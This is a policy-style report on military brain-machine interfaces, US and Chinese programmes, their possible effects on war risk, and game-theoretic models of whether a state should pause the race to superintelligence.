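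## What brain-machine interfaces can do and who develops them for military use

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wants brain-machine interfaces for healthy soldiers as well as injured ones. Al Emondi, who managed its main programme for healthy soldiers, expected drones, AI and cyber operations to make some conflicts too fast for people to manage with existing technology. He argued in Battelle's *Magnetism Plays Key Roles in DARPA Research to Develop Brain-Machine Interface* (2021) that a better interface could let commanders "remain meaningfully involved". So far the devices mostly help paralysed people do what others do with their hands and voices.

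### From brain signal to command

Suppose a woman with a damaged spinal cord tries to move her hand to the right. Nerve cells in her motor cortex, a part of the brain that directs movement, still fire, although the message never reaches her arm. An interface can use that activity:

1. A chip counts the electrical pulses that the electrodes pick up in each fraction of a second.
2. A program called a decoder works out from the counts which movement she intends.
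3. A computer moves a cursor to match.
4. She sees the result and corrects it, as anyone does with a mouse.

A simple decoder might use two cells, one that fires faster when she tries to move right and another that fires faster when she tries to move left. It could set the cursor's speed by subtracting the second rate from the first. If the cells fire 30 and 10 times a second, the cursor moves right at 20 units a second. But firing rates vary, and a moment later the same intention might produce rates of 24 and 15. Using more cells helps because their errors partly cancel out. If the errors are independent, averaging over 100 cells cuts the typical error to a tenth of a single cell's.

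To train a modern AI decoder, the user tries to make a series of known movements while the software records her brain activity. Speech decoders work similarly, but estimate which sounds she is trying to make. A language model then picks the most likely words, so a mistake can produce a fluent sentence she never intended. *Action Potentials* (Hensing and Schlecht, 2025), a report for a Berlin think tank, notes that engineers have achieved this without truly understanding how the brain encodes information.

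That gap in knowledge matters more when a device sends information into the brain. An electrode can pass a small current into nearby cells and make them fire. Cochlear implants restore hearing by stimulating the nerve from the ear, and deep brain stimulators reduce tremors. Kosal and Putney, in *Neurotechnology and international security*, explain why sending more complex information is much harder than reading signals out. A decoder needs only a reliable pattern, but sending a map or an order requires knowing which cells to stimulate and when.

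### Implants and headsets

The closer a sensor is to the cells, the clearer its signal and the greater the medical risk.

| Type of device | Where the sensors are | What they record | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrating electrodes | Inside the brain tissue | Pulses from single cells | Brain surgery, and scarring that weakens the signal |
| Surface electrodes | On the brain or the membrane around it | Combined activity of many cells | Surgery, and less detail |
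| Stent electrodes | In a blood vessel of the brain | Combined activity of many cells | A catheter through the blood vessels, and less detail |
| EEG headset | On the scalp | Blurred activity of large areas | Blinks and head movements disturb the signal |

Electroencephalography (EEG) is cheap and safe, and companies already sell EEG headsets that claim to measure attention or relaxation. Hensing and Schlecht write that any sophisticated control of a machine still requires an implant. In an experiment that Meta reported in 2025, healthy volunteers typed sentences while researchers tried to reconstruct the text from their brain signals alone. The researchers got about two thirds of the characters wrong with EEG and about a third wrong with a magnetic scanner, which is far too large to wear.

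### Performance beside a keyboard and a joystick

Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) gives figures for the implants made by Neuralink, the company Elon Musk co-founded. The figures are the company's own, published in January without peer review. Several of Neuralink's 21 participants had reached 8 to 10 bits of information a second, the same range as an able-bodied person using a mouse, and one had exceeded 10 in his first week. Ten bits a second is roughly one correct click a second on a grid of 1,024 squares, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

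Participants also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stood for letters. An ordinary typist types about 50, and people speak about 150.

In 2023 researchers at Stanford University used a speech implant to decode 62 words a minute from a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly, but about 24 per cent of the words were wrong. A year later a team at the University of California, Davis, had an error rate of about 2.5 per cent with a man who had ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He conversed at about 32 words a minute.

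These implants can transform the life of someone who cannot move or speak, but for a soldier with working hands, the best of them would be about as good as a computer mouse. They would also save little time. A nerve signal takes only about 20 milliseconds to travel from the brain to the hand, and most of a person's reaction time is spent seeing and deciding, which this kind of interface does not speed up. An implant would be more useful as an extra channel for someone whose hands were already busy.

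Durability is another problem. Many implants fail after about a year because the signal deteriorates or mechanical faults shorten battery life, according to *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (September 2026), a report by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created. The threads of Neuralink's first implant partly retracted from the patient's brain. The company says it made changes, that the signal then improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that the device has caused no serious harm. Most of those participants had not had their implants long enough to show how long the devices last.

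By November more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the kind meant to provide the main evidence for approval. The implant remains experimental, and a successful trial would not guarantee permission to sell it (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

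AI may make a slow interface more useful. In another Neuralink trial, a participant used his implant to give orders to an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a computer. The agent is based on Grok, a model made by another of Musk's companies. He also phoned his wife in a synthetic voice. According to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), only one person had tried these prototypes and Neuralink had published no detailed data on their speed or accuracy. A commander could similarly tell a group of drones to search a valley without steering each one, though anyone who can talk could give the same order by radio.

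### What the American military has tried

DARPA has funded this research since the early 2000s, usually through programmes of $50 million to $100 million each. It helped fund the development of the stent electrode. In 2015 a paralysed woman flew a simulated F-35 fighter through a brain-machine interface. This showed that a person could steer an aircraft with brain signals, but not that doing so worked better than steering by hand. IARPA, the research agency for American intelligence, ran a programme called SHARP to find ways to improve the reasoning of people who already performed well.

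In 2018 DARPA announced Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3), the programme Emondi managed. It was meant for able-bodied troops, few of whom could be expected to accept brain surgery. DARPA told applicants that it might not consider small improvements to EEG. DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) names the six organisations that won funding, including Battelle, Rice University and Carnegie Mellon University.

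DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* calls for a portable device that can read from and write to 16 separate points in 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue, a cube about 2.5 millimetres wide, within 50 milliseconds. Troops might use it to control drones, run cyber defences or work with computers on several tasks at once. The device would have to work from outside the skull with the precision of existing implants, even though bone and tissue scatter and weaken the signals passing through them.

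IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program* describes two teams that tried to avoid that obstacle by putting something into the brain without surgery. Rice planned to use a virus to make nerve cells produce proteins that would reveal when the cells were active. Battelle planned to inject magnetic nanoparticles, guide them into place with a magnet, and use them to convert magnetic signals into electrical ones and back again. Healthy pilots might be almost as reluctant to accept a virus or an injection of particles as an operation.

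The published results fall well short of N3's target, a portable device that reads and writes in a human brain within 50 milliseconds. According to the trade site I-Connect007, Battelle's team said it had demonstrated the basic physics of its particles in the first phase, including activating nerve cells without contact. The team would have prepared for human trials only if DARPA had selected it for the third phase. In 2022 the Rice team reported using magnetic fields to make genetically altered fruit flies spread their wings in under a second. DARPA now lists N3 as complete, with no mention on its programme page of a device that met the goals.

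### What is known about the Chinese military's work

According to Hensing and Schlecht, Beijing's city government set up the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in 2018 with several universities and institutes, including the army's Academy of Military Science. This link gives the armed forces access to leading civilian research, but it does not show that the institute is building anything for them.

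The evidence about military projects is weaker. The Science and Technology Commission of China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, has reportedly overseen several programmes on combining human and machine intelligence, but little is known about what they have produced. The Science and Technology Commission's director has said that "human-machine hybrid intelligence will be the highest form of future intelligence". This is a statement of ambition, and Emondi had equally ambitious hopes for N3.

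In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes, partly over "purported brain-control weaponry", but did not describe any such weapon. According to *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race* (Platt, 2026), the Pentagon has also said that Chinese military researchers are studying brain interfaces to enhance soldiers' mental abilities.

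DARPA publishes its goals and names its contractors, whereas China's military programmes are mostly secret. So the lack of published Chinese results is only weak evidence that China has none, and it is no evidence that China is ahead.

### China's first approved implant

In March 2026 China's medical regulator approved NEO, an implant made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, for commercial use. NSCEB calls this the world's first such approval for an implantable brain-computer interface. Companies had sold deep brain stimulators for decades, but doctors do not usually count these as brain-computer interfaces. NEO is the size of a coin and rests on the membrane around the brain. It uses eight sensors to control a robotic glove that helps people with spinal injuries in the neck move a hand.

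Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes inside the brain and can control a cursor, a phone or a robotic arm. China's NEO does much less but is also less invasive, which probably made it easier to approve and helped China become the first to sell a device.

China's government had already prepared the market. In the summer of 2025 it issued a strategy that made brain-computer interfaces a national "future industry", alongside quantum technology and 6G. The strategy calls for major technical breakthroughs by 2027 and two or three globally competitive companies by 2030. NEO had a billing code within 48 hours of its approval because officials had created payment categories for such implants about a year earlier. Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, does not currently cover implantable interfaces.

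American companies have raised more money, but Chinese companies are catching up. Hensing and Schlecht cite about $1.5 billion in new funding for American neurotechnology companies in 2024. Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025. Platt reports that Chinese interface companies raised about $890 million in the first half of 2026, more than four times what they raised in all of 2025. Merge Labs, a newer American company, raised $252 million from OpenAI and others for an ultrasound interface that needs no implant. If it worked, it would suit soldiers much better than Neuralink's implant.

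Counts of neurotechnology companies depend heavily on the definition used. Hensing and Schlecht list 117 American and eight Chinese firms that make neurotechnology mainly for consumers. A Chinese state-affiliated institute counted more than 100 Chinese neurotechnology firms of all kinds in 2023.

#### The American commission's warning

NSCEB's staff wrote the September analysis after a meeting with experts in April, and it does not necessarily reflect the commission's official position. The staff argue that China is becoming the world leader while the United States has no national strategy. At least six American agencies fund or regulate the technology without shared goals. Funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the main public programme for brain research, has fallen by about half in three years. American laboratories are also short of monkeys for testing implants, and research monkeys have historically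 come mostly from China. The staff recommend a national coordination office, faster trials and quicker decisions on insurance coverage. Senator Todd Young, who chairs the commission, told Axios that China was advancing strategic technologies faster than the United States could (*Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry*).

NEO's approval supports that claim. The staff also write that new neurological treatments take 11.1 years on average to win American approval and that only 5.9 per cent succeed, but these figures come from a study of drug development, which is a poor guide to devices. Platt compares device reviews under each country's fast-track procedure and finds a smaller gap, with an average of about 180 days in China and, at best, just over 300 in the United States.

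The staff also give little evidence for military use. They say countries could use interfaces to control drone swarms "at the speed of thought", and cite a 2019 magazine article and a 2025 post on a Red Cross blog. They do not identify any system that does this.

### A prediction of Chinese adoption

Kosal and Putney predicted in 2022 that China would be the first to adopt brain-computer interfaces widely, in both the commercial and the military sectors. They thought the United States would be first if research capacity mattered most, because it had a larger share of the market and planned to spend $6 billion on its brain project, compared with China's $1 billion. China would be first if government structure, official goals, culture and the supply of research monkeys mattered more. China had about 300,000 monkeys in breeding colonies, while the United States had at most 40,000.

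To choose between these possibilities, Kosal and Putney looked at who was already using the devices. Media reports described Chinese state-owned companies that made train drivers and power workers wear EEG headsets to monitor their attention, and they found no similar reports from the United States. They assumed that early use would lead to wider use. This evidence is weak because the headsets may not have worked well and media reports are a poor way to count users. Their measure of culture is also weak because it relies largely on surveys of IBM employees. They acknowledge that better information about China could change their conclusion.

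NEO's approval fits Kosal and Putney's prediction, and the way it happened fits part of their explanation. American companies had more money and better implants, but Chinese officials had coordinated approval and payment. The approval is not evidence about whether culture matters, because a paralysed patient's reasons for wanting an implant have little to do with whether healthy people trust the technology. Approval is also not widespread adoption, and NEO is a medical device, whereas Kosal and Putney were mainly interested in use by healthy people. In the market for healthy users, neither country has moved far beyond headsets with limited functions.

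The military half of the prediction remains untested. No armed force is publicly known to issue a brain-machine interface for regular use, as opposed to testing one. NSCEB's staff wanted to alert Congress to Chinese progress and had strong reason to mention a Chinese military device if they knew of one, but they described military uses only as a possibility. Secret devices may exist, though their makers would still have to choose between operating on healthy soldiers and relying on a much poorer signal from outside the skull.

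## Whether brain-machine interfaces would make war more likely

No armed force is known to use brain-machine interfaces regularly, so any link to war depends on what better devices might do. Writers have proposed four ways such devices could add to the danger. Interfaces might let people direct drones or cyber operations much faster, which would push rivals to adopt them too. They might improve soldiers and analysts enough to shift the balance of power, or a rival might fear that they had. They might give an enemy a way to attack people's minds. They might also help developers build better AI, which would in turn improve the interfaces.

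### Faster control of machines

Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), assess the security risks of brain-machine interfaces. They report that some analysts now see people as the least efficient part of a force full of fast, AI-enabled systems. Mantellassi and Madziwa think controlling uncrewed vehicles is one of the most likely military uses of the interfaces. If Chinese operators could steer drones by thought and American operators still used joysticks, American commanders would want interfaces as well.

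In 2020 RAND ran a wargame in which players had a set of imaginary brain-machine interfaces for two future battles in cities. The players expected the interfaces to speed up communication, improve the shared picture of the battle, and let one person control several machines. But the game assumed that the devices worked, and players said the devices' value would depend largely on how accurate and reliable they were in combat. Direct communication between brains looked like the most transformative application, but Mantellassi and Madziwa describe it as a proof of concept with significant challenges ahead.

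Designers must also trade accuracy against speed. Suppose a decoder checks a drone operator's brain activity ten times a second and wrongly detects a command in one check out of 10,000. It will issue a false command about every 17 minutes, which is far too often for a weapon. The designers could require the same signal in three consecutive checks, but that would delay every real command by a fifth of a second. It might not remove the errors either, because a single blink can disturb several checks in a row.

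A more basic objection is that an interface cannot make anyone think faster. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in and act on information at only about 10 bits a second, although their senses collect about a billion. For example, a fast typist produces two words, or ten characters, a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits a second.

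Thinking limits people's speed more than their hands do. In one event, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a recent record holder memorised one in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. Competitors usually spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, and an interface that removed the turning would not speed up the studying. According to Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Elon Musk hopes that a direct link to a computer will solve what he calls the "bandwidth problem" of slow speech and writing. If Zheng and Meister are right, a faster link would be idle most of the time while its user decided what to do.

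Their figure is approximate, and their own table includes estimates of up to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle accepts that people seem to stay below 50 bits a second, although he writes for Paradromics, a company that makes interfaces, and has a commercial reason to prefer a high limit. Steering each drone in a swarm of 100 by choosing among eight directions once a second would take three bits per drone, or 300 bits a second in total, which is at least six times that limit. Software therefore has to fly the drones while a person sets the goal, and choosing between "attack" and "withdraw" takes only one bit.

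If software can do the flying, an armed force that wants maximum speed would do better to automate the operator's decisions than to give the operator a brain-machine interface. Competition over speed is therefore mainly a reason to adopt autonomous weapons.

Interfaces could still matter because governments have promised to keep people in control. Moreno, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation*, describe a Pentagon rule that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An operator who approved each attack through an interface might formally satisfy such a rule. Mantellassi and Madziwa warn that a faster exchange between person and machine could leave less time for thought and give the algorithm more influence. If the device also sent information into the brain, the operator might not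 be able to tell its suggestions from their own ideas. The interface would then make governments more comfortable with fast machines without helping people supervise them better.

#### Nuclear decisions

*Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* (Favaro and Schwarz, 2022) describes hypothetical uses of brain-machine interfaces at three points in a nuclear decision. An officer like Stanislav Petrov might receive a missile warning directly in his brain, with less chance to question it. Military advisers might receive an AI system's recommendations the same way while the president was deciding. Launch crews might receive and authenticate their orders through linked interfaces.

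The United States can already launch land-based missiles within about five minutes of a decision and submarine missiles within fifteen. Saving a few seconds would barely help a country whose submarines can survive a first strike, so it has little reason to accept the extra risk of error. Favaro and Schwarz do not show that any government plans such a system, and they tell readers to be sceptical of hype about human enhancement.

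They also see a possible benefit in sensors that show when missile crews need rest, since crews on long nuclear alerts have reported hallucinations and lapses of attention. Detecting a general state such as fatigue is technically much easier than reading commands from the brain. The first interfaces in nuclear forces, if there are any, could therefore make an accident less likely.

### Better soldiers and analysts

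Enhancement could shift the balance between great powers only if a device improved healthy, well-trained people by a useful amount, outside the laboratory and in large numbers. The evidence that any device can do this is thin so far. Moreno and colleagues describe a commercial headset that stimulates the brain with a weak electric current, which the US Navy reportedly tested on its SEAL commandos at five sites. It reportedly reduced the effects of lost sleep, but its makers had designed it to improve physical performance, and the evidence that it helped people think was anecdotal.

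Even a device that worked would have a limited effect on national power. Suppose China gave 20,000 intelligence analysts an implant that made each 10 per cent more productive. That would be equivalent to adding 2,000 analysts, and the United States could match it by hiring people or buying better software. The effect could be larger in jobs that few people can do, such as commanding a submarine, but better commanders would not give China more submarines. If the gains came slowly, a rival would also have time to respond.

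Fear of enhancement could have larger effects than enhancement itself. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show how many soldiers have implants or how well the implants work. Mantellassi and Madziwa describe a possible "enhancement race" in which states try to outdo each other and neglect safety and ethics. They cite experts who think governments increasingly see developing their own weaponised neurotechnology as the best protection against that of others. This is the security dilemma again, and it could begin before anyone had a useful device.

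Some writers think the race has already started. Gielas, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, calls the American and Chinese work "a new kind of arms race" in an article for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). She says that Israel and Russia are also developing military interfaces. The introduction to her article mentions field tests by the United States and China, but neither the introduction nor the article describes one. Part of her evidence about China is its payment categories for implants, which mainly concern patients. Both countries clearly want the technology, but in an arms race they would also be building up military capabilities in response to each other.

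Forecasts in this field have a poor record. In the 1970s the computer scientist Jacques Vidal wrote that using brain signals to control artificial limbs or spaceships was "potentially around the corner". Moreno and colleagues recall a 2009 report by the US National Research Council that listed brain-reading sensors in army helmets as an opportunity for the next five to ten years, a period that ended in 2019. A government that believed such forecasts about its rival could spend heavily to match devices that did not exist, as the United States did in the late 1950s when it feared a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. Fear of this "missile gap" led to a build-up and more tension, though not directly to war.

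### Hacking, accidents and the laws of war

Mantellassi and Madziwa avoid the term "brain hacking" partly because someone who hacks an implant is attacking a computer. An attacker might steal a soldier's neural data, disable the device, or feed it false signals so that a drone the soldier was controlling turned the wrong way. Researchers have shown that networked interfaces are vulnerable to such attacks. But to alter the user's brain activity directly, the attacker would need a device that stimulates the brain as well as reading it. Such attacks could matter in a war only if soldiers relied on connected interfaces.

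If militaries used brain-machine interfaces to control weapons, attribution would be harder than it is for an ordinary cyberattack. Suppose a drone that an American operator controlled through such an interface fired on a Chinese patrol boat near Taiwan. The operator might have meant to fire, the decoder might have misread a passing thought, or a third country might have hacked the link. Chinese leaders would have to decide how to respond before anyone knew what had happened, and they would have little reason to trust an American explanation.

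Gielas examines a similar problem in the laws of war, under which someone must be responsible for an unlawful killing. Brain activity is sometimes ambiguous, so investigators may be unable to tell whether the soldier intended to kill or the decoder made an error. The device might even react to brain activity the soldier was unaware of. She also worries that a government might treat a soldier with an implant as part of a weapon system, which could weaken the soldier's legal protection.

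She also sees possible benefits. Better information could help soldiers distinguish civilians from combatants. A device that monitored stress could pass a decision from an overwhelmed soldier to a calmer one. Its records might show whether an attack was deliberate, which could help two governments after an accident if both trusted the records. But constant monitoring would expose soldiers' private mental states to their commanders.

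A ban on all military interfaces could hold back treatments for patients, so Gielas does not propose one. She points to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits a narrow class of weapons but allows other lasers. States could similarly forbid soldiers to fire weapons directly through an interface. That rule would prevent the accident near Taiwan, because a misread thought could no longer fire a weapon. Operators could still use an interface to receive information or steer a camera.

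### Weapons said to control or impair the mind

The best-known official allegation about such weapons came in December 2021, when the US Commerce Department cited "purported brain-control weaponry" in sanctioning China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) required American exporters to get a licence before sending them anything covered by US export rules, and officials would normally refuse it.

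The department did not say which institute was working on the weapon or claim that the weapon worked. The twelve bodies included institutes for blood transfusion and veterinary research, so most of them probably had little to do with brains. To add an organisation to the list, officials need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it threatens American interests. They published no evidence, though they may have had some that was secret.

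"Brain-control weaponry" could mean a weapon that its user steers with brain signals or one that affects an enemy's brain. According to a press summary by the Indian research centre CCAS, a senior American official mentioned gene editing, human performance enhancement and brain-machine interfaces as possible future military applications, which fits the first meaning better. But Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in a statement quoted in The Record's *Biden Puts Top Chinese Military Medical Institute on Export Control Blacklist* that China was using these technologies "to pursue control over its people". The sanctions are therefore good evidence that Washington was worried about Chinese military biotechnology, but very weak evidence that China had a weapon that could affect an enemy's brain.

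The methods that scientists describe in detail would be more useful against a prisoner than an army. Munyon (2018), in *Neuroethics of Non-primary Brain Computer Interface*, separates devices that restore or improve abilities from those that disrupt a person's autonomy. His disruptive examples are interrogation, pacification and torture, such as stimulating the brain through the skull to cause pain. He also mentions research on detecting lies from brain signals. These uses would be serious abuses, but they require placing equipment on or near the victim's head, which an enemy cannot easily do to a general in another country.

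Mantellassi and Madziwa also discuss drugs, biological agents and devices that might impair the thinking of whole groups. They call the threat "speculative and open to debate" and think new treaties devoted to neurotechnology are premature. Existing bans on chemical and biological weapons would already cover many such agents.

An accusation can cause trouble even if no one has proved that a weapon exists. From 2016, American diplomats in Cuba, and later in other countries, reported sudden headaches, dizziness and difficulty concentrating. Some officials suspected a foreign attack. In 2023, most of the American intelligence agencies that investigated judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible, though the dispute continued. The case shows that an attack is hard to prove or disprove when its symptoms have many ordinary causes, and that governments can tolerate such a suspicion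 for years, at least when no military crisis forces them to act on it.

### Interfaces and AI improving each other

AI has clearly helped interfaces by decoding brain signals. For the two technologies to advance each other, interfaces would also have to speed up AI development. Developers might use neural data to train AI systems, or AI researchers might use interfaces to work faster.

Early work on the first idea uses a characteristic signal that people's brains produce within a fraction of a second of seeing a machine make a mistake. Gielas describes experiments in which researchers used such signals to correct robots and AI systems, much as developers train a system by rewarding good answers. This could be useful when a person has no free hand to press a button. But each signal conveys little more than "right" or "wrong", and developers can already collect millions of such judgements from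 people at keyboards.

Brain-machine interfaces that sped up researchers would make less difference as AI took over more of their work. Suppose people account for half the time that a research project takes, and interfaces let them work 20 per cent faster. The project then goes about 9 per cent faster. If AI does most of the work and people account for only a tenth of the time, the same interfaces speed up the project by less than 2 per cent. Interfaces would therefore help least when AI was advancing fastest, so they are unlikely to give a country a sudden lead.

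Mantellassi and Madziwa point out that biased training data and false outputs are also problems for any brain-machine interface that relies on AI to interpret the brain.

### The likeliest danger and its timing

The most plausible way for brain-machine interfaces to lead to war between great powers is by giving people faster control of machines, because a navy that reacts even slightly late could lose a ship. Interfaces would probably add to the danger of automated decisions rather than create a separate danger. They would matter most if governments kept a person in the process for legal or political reasons but refused to give that person time to think.

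Brain-machine interfaces are unlikely to raise the risk of war before the 2030s. When DARPA chose research teams in 2019 to develop headsets for healthy troops, it wanted the devices ready within four years, IEEE Spectrum reported. But Pulkit Grover, who helped lead one of the teams, told MIT Technology Review, "Nothing like this is [now] possible, and it's really hard to do." Even if a headset as precise as an implant appeared in 2030, an armed force would still have to test it, buy it in quantity and train people to fight with it. Autonomous drones would improve over the same years and might leave few jobs for which the headset was worth having.

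Enhancement could affect military power over several decades, if safe devices ever produce large and lasting gains in healthy people. Suspicion could cause trouble much sooner, because it does not require a working device. An American commander who fell ill during a confrontation over Taiwan might blame a Chinese weapon, and an unexplained accusation like the one made in 2021 would make that explanation easier to believe. The United States could reduce this risk by publishing what it knows about the alleged Chinese programme, or by privately telling China what it suspects before a crisis begins.

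## Whether a state that stops racing loses

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, answered that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. Ferguson doubts that even a treaty would help, since every country would have to keep it and nobody could reliably check that they did. Both objections assume that a state does worse by stopping than by racing if a rival carries on. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that is true.

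### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Suppose the United States and China each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of them, using invented numbers in which higher is better. The same numbers apply to the other state.

| This state | Its rival | Value with no risk of disaster | Value if racing brings a chance d of disaster | Value if d is 0.2 |
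|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Races | Holds back | 5 | 5 − 15d | 2 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 − 12d | −0.4 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | −10d | −2 |

If we set aside the risk of disaster for now, the United States gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back when China holds back. When China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China can reason the same way, so both race and get 2 instead of 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither confessed. In this game, a state that stops racing does lose. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds this structure behind the common argument that "if we don't build it, then they will", but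 denies that AI fits it.

Now suppose that whenever at least one state races, there is a chance d that someone loses control of the AI and both states lose everything, which counts as −10. Racing against a rival that holds back then gives 5 with probability 1 − d and −10 with probability d:

5(1 − d) − 10d = 5 − 15d

Mutual restraint still gives 4, while racing against a rival that holds back gives 5 − 15d. Holding back is therefore the better reply to restraint when d, the chance of disaster, is above 1/15, or about 7 per cent. Against a rival that races, racing gives 2(1 − d) − 10d = 2 − 12d, and holding back gives −10d. Racing is better by 2 − 2d, which is positive unless disaster is certain.

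Each state now wants to do whatever the other does. This is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both wait for it, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who trusts the other should wait, and one who doesn't should go after the hare. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. But in the table, the same race can be either game, depending on how dangerous it is.

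How much trust does a state need? Let p be the probability that its rival will hold back, and let d be 0.2.

- Holding back gives 4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2.
- Racing gives 2p − 0.4(1 − p) = 2.4p − 0.4.

The two are equal when 3.6p = 1.6, so p = 4/9. A state should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above about 44 per cent. This threshold is 78 per cent if the risk of disaster is 10 per cent, and 29 per cent if the risk is 30 per cent, so the more a state fears disaster, the less it needs to trust its rival before holding back.

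Both governments have to believe in the danger, though. If Washington puts the risk at 20 per cent but Beijing puts it at 5, Beijing will race whatever Washington does. If Washington knows this, it should race too, since a payoff of −0.4 is better than −2. Rendall and colleagues worry that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival, and in this game the officials would be right to accept it.

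*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), found a similar pattern. In its model, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by spending less on safety. They will probably accelerate if being first is worth more than the perceived risks. If the risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but they may still accelerate. The study assumes that one of the two will certainly build AGI, so neither can prevent it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

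### If the rival will race anyway

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a disaster, however bad, would not stop states from racing. If a rival is about to deploy a dangerous system, a state faces the same expected harm from disaster whether it races or holds back, so that harm does not affect its choice. In the table, when the rival races, the state's payoffs for racing and for holding back both include −10d. Making the disaster ten times worse would change both terms to −100d and leave the gap between the payoffs at 2 − 2d. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which states race even though they expect to lose by it. In the table, both states race, and each has an expected payoff of −0.4.

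Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. Tan shows that a government has an extra incentive to be first if it thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. This incentive equals the harm from a disaster multiplied by the difference in risk. If the government puts the risk of disaster at 10 per cent for its own system and 20 per cent for its rival's, the extra incentive is 1 when a disaster would do 10 units of harm, and 10 when it would do 100. Both governments can think their own system is safer, though at least one of them must be wrong.

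Tan's result depends on the assumption that a state cannot reduce the danger by holding back. Suppose instead that each racing state adds its own independent 20 per cent chance of disaster. If both race, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and each gets 2 × 0.64 − 10 × 0.36 = −2.32. A state that holds back against a racer still gets −2, so it does better by stopping even if its rival doesn't. With these payoffs, stopping is better against a racing rival whenever the risk each racer adds is above one in six.

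Which assumption is more realistic depends on how the race would end. Only the winner's mistakes would matter if the first superintelligence ended the race, but if several developers could each release a dangerous system, each additional developer would add to the risk.

Roussel and colleagues find that a state can reduce the danger by pausing unilaterally, even though they assume that only the winner's mistakes matter. In their model, a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses gives up speed for safety and causes no disaster if it wins. It still wins 18 per cent of the time against an equally capable racer, which lowers the chance of disaster from 15 to about 12 per cent.

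That small reduction justifies pausing only if a disaster is extremely bad. If a safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory 0 and a disaster −C, then pausing against a rival that keeps racing has an expected value of about 0.182 − 0.1226C, while racing has one of 0.425 − 0.15C. Pausing is better once C is above about 8.9. If the rival also pauses, C needs to be above only about 1.6. A government that thought human extinction was more than nine times as bad as victory was good should therefore stop racing, even if its rival carried on.

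The result changes if one state is ahead. Suppose the leading state would win nine times in ten if both raced or both paused. It should then pause once C reaches about 1, whatever its rival does, and it would still win about two thirds of the time against a rival that kept racing. The weaker state, however, would keep racing until C reached about 3.7. If the American lead were that large, the United States could be right to pause even though China was right to keep racing.

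Roussel and colleagues, whose paper has not been peer-reviewed, think governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. As evidence, they cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They also cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, though voters' fears affect the race only if they change what leaders do.

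### A race between cautious and careless teams

Much of this work builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They were interested in how many precautions each team would drop, rather than whether it would stop altogether. Their race works like this:

1. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. It chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
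3. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.

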